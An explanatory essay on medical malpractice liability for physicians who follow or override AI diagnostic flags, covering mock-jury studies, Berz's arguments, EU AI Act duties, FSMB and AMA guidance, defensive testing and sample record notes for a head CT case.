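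Jurors were more lenient towards physicians who accepted AI advice to give standard care than towards those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care did not receive similar leniency. The safest choice was therefore to agree with both the AI and ordinary practice. The study concerned treatment and predates the wide use of chatbots, but together with Bernstein's results it suggests that jurors are harder on physicians who override AI than one would expect if following and overriding it were equally risky.

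### When overriding a better system is negligent

According to Berz, showing that the software was more accurate than the average radiologist does not generally prove that a reasonable radiologist would have followed it. The software may not outperform the radiologist in the case, and even a good system may do badly on a patient unlike those in its training data. To win on the software's accuracy, she thinks, the patient would have to show that its superiority was decisive for this particular doctor and patient, which is rarely possible.

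In her view, physicians currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations. A duty could arise if the system has regulatory approval, suits the case at hand and has been endorsed by a body such as NICE, and if the physician can understand, in clinical terms, why it produced its output.

Once those conditions hold, overriding the system isn't automatically negligent, but the physician has to explain why they did it. Good explanations include that the patient falls outside the tool's intended use or that there is evidence of bias in the training data. Berz says that mere unease or a few bad experiences with an endorsed tool don't justify declining to use it at all, and presumably they don't justify rejecting its output either. As physicians come to accept a system as reliable for a particular task, following it may become part of ordinary competent practice, and physicians will need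 a better explanation for departing from it.

Requiring endorsement makes sense because a single physician can't test a product on thousands of scans. It is harder to defend requiring the physician to understand the output. Berz suggests tools such as image maps that highlight what influenced the result, but in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, such explanations did little to help clinicians notice a biased model. A hospital's count of how often a detector was right when it contradicted the physician would be a sounder basis for a duty, even if nobody could explain any single flag.

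The Stockholm researchers measured how often each detector was wrong without looking inside any of them, and a court could use such figures much as it uses figures for a blood test. Berz therefore goes too far when she also argues that Hand's comparison fails for opaque systems because nobody can estimate the risk in the individual case. Her worry about averages is sounder, because a detector can improve care overall while failing patients with a rare disease or from a minority that the training data left out. A physician who knows about this has a good reason to depart from its result.

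She doesn't think a physician may ignore a flag with no visible explanation. If the consequences could be grave, she writes, the lack of an explanation may itself create a duty to investigate further. This fits the head CT case well, where the radiologist needn't accept that there is a bleed but would be unwise to let the patient leave without checking an old scan, repeating the scan or getting a second reading.

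If the physician and the algorithm still disagree, Berz prefers different procedures for different settings. In emergencies and cancer care, a hospital could automatically send the case to another human reviewer. She also considers combining the algorithm's analysis with a second medical opinion a practical compromise. For longer disputes, she proposes the procedures hospitals already use when clinicians disagree about a patient's best interests, such as peer review and ethics consultation, and perhaps standing panels of physicians, data scientists, lawyers and ethicists. A panel could write a rule for each product in advance, since it could not meet in the ten minutes before a patient leaves the emergency department. A physician who had followed the rule could cite it in court.

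### What the written rules require

The EU's AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess it, which is true of most diagnostic software. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can override them, understand their limits and guard against automation bias. Under Article 26, hospitals must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

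These duties do not yet bind makers and users of medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. Even once they apply, Article 14 won't help a court decide whether dismissing a particular flag was careless. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health won't either, and it isn't legally binding.

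The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians, issued more specific guidance in 2024. Under this guidance, a physician who departs from an AI recommendation should document the reason and be ready to defend it. A physician who follows one should also be able to give a reason, because following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The guidance is advice to state boards rather than law, but a lawyer could use it to show what the profession expects.

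In earlier principles, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for physicians' liability for AI to be limited and to follow existing malpractice law. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In the framework, the AMA also objects to indemnification clauses, contract terms that can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses.

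In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. If a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to take responsibility for harmful errors. It would also require developers to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Bettelheim reports that the AMA has in mind cases such as a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, where the physician may be unable to check the data behind it.

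That complaint is fair, since physicians can't correct errors they can't detect. But the proposal does little for a radiologist who overrides a correct flag, because the product worked and the radiologist's decision caused the harm. If legislators protected only physicians who follow AI, they would give physicians one more reason to defer to it. The disclosure rule would be more even-handed, because a radiologist could use the performance data to decide whether to trust a flag, and a jury could use it to judge that decision.

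### Defensive testing

A physician who fears a lawsuit can order another test mainly to protect themselves rather than the patient, a practice doctors call defensive medicine. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, argues that the penalty for disagreeing with AI and being wrong encourages this practice, which causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises healthcare costs for everyone. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

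Not every test that follows a flag is defensive. The woman in the head CT case should stay overnight even if nobody could sue. Fear of a lawsuit does harm when it lowers the threshold for acting on a flag. In the earlier example of a patient who would have to stop a badly needed anticoagulant, the threshold was 20%. A radiologist who dreads a lawsuit may treat a missed bleed as 4 times worse than it is for the patient, which lowers the threshold to about 6%. If that patient's chance of a bleed is 10%, she then loses a drug she needs because of a risk to the radiologist.

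Following every flag also leads to more unnecessary scans with some products than with others. In Stockholm, a radiologist who ordered a repeat scan whenever Aidoc contradicted a normal reading would have ordered one or two unnecessary scans for each bleed found. With the anonymous detector that often marked the falx, the figure would have been around 30. A hospital that buys the second product should expect many repeat scans if it does nothing to ease its radiologists' worries about juries.

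The mock-jury studies recorded jurors' opinions rather than physicians' orders, so they don't show how much extra testing AI flags cause. But physicians have an obvious incentive to order tests when AI flags something, and the loss of patients' trust that Madanay and colleagues measured may add to it.

### What to write in the record

Notes made at the time are often the only evidence of why a physician disagreed. Berz advises hospitals to record the system's output and how the clinician came to accept, modify or reject it. English judges can draw conclusions against a party who failed to keep evidence. In one case, an employer hadn't carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court looked more favourably on the injured worker's account. In another, a call log was missing but nobody had a duty to preserve it, so the court drew no such conclusion. Berz expects courts to reason similarly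 if a hospital can't produce an AI's output or show what the physician did with it.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may not be long enough. In England a patient generally has three years to sue from when she learns of the injury, and a missed cancer can take a long time to appear. Some hospitals already keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A radiologist should therefore assume that a lawyer will be able to see the AI's flag, but will know why the radiologist dismissed it only if somebody wrote down the reason.

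"AI flag noted, disagree" is almost useless, because it proves that the radiologist saw the warning and gives no reason for rejecting it. If the radiologist in the head CT case has found last year's scan, a better note might read:

> "I read the scan before seeing the software result and saw no bleeding. The software then flagged a possible bleed along the falx. I looked again and compared the scan with last year's CT, and the bright line is unchanged. It is most likely thickened membrane. No repeat scan is needed. I discussed this with the emergency physician, who will tell the patient when to come back."

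The note takes under a minute to write. It records the first reading separately, which Bernstein's second experiment suggests may matter to a jury, and it includes a fact that the software didn't have. It doesn't claim that the software is unreliable, which the radiologist might have to defend with figures. If the system doesn't store the product's name and version automatically, including them would help, because an update can change how often the flags are wrong.

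A physician who defers should leave a note as well:

> "I read the scan before seeing the software result and saw no bleeding. The software flagged a possible bleed along the falx. I looked again and still think it is probably membrane, but I have no earlier scan to compare and can't rule out a small bleed. I recommend overnight observation and a repeat CT."

A note recording the physician's doubts is useful whatever the repeat scan shows, though some physicians will be reluctant to write one. It explains why a healthy woman spent a night in hospital if the scan is clear, and keeps the record accurate about what the radiologist first saw if there is a bleed. Changing the first reading to match the software would also distort the hospital's count of how often each was right when they disagreed.

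Full notes on every dismissed flag would take too much time in a breast clinic where the software gives 39% of scans a raised score. For an obvious artefact, a single click on "surgical clip" or "old scar" is enough. The physician should write more when the flag could have changed the patient's care.
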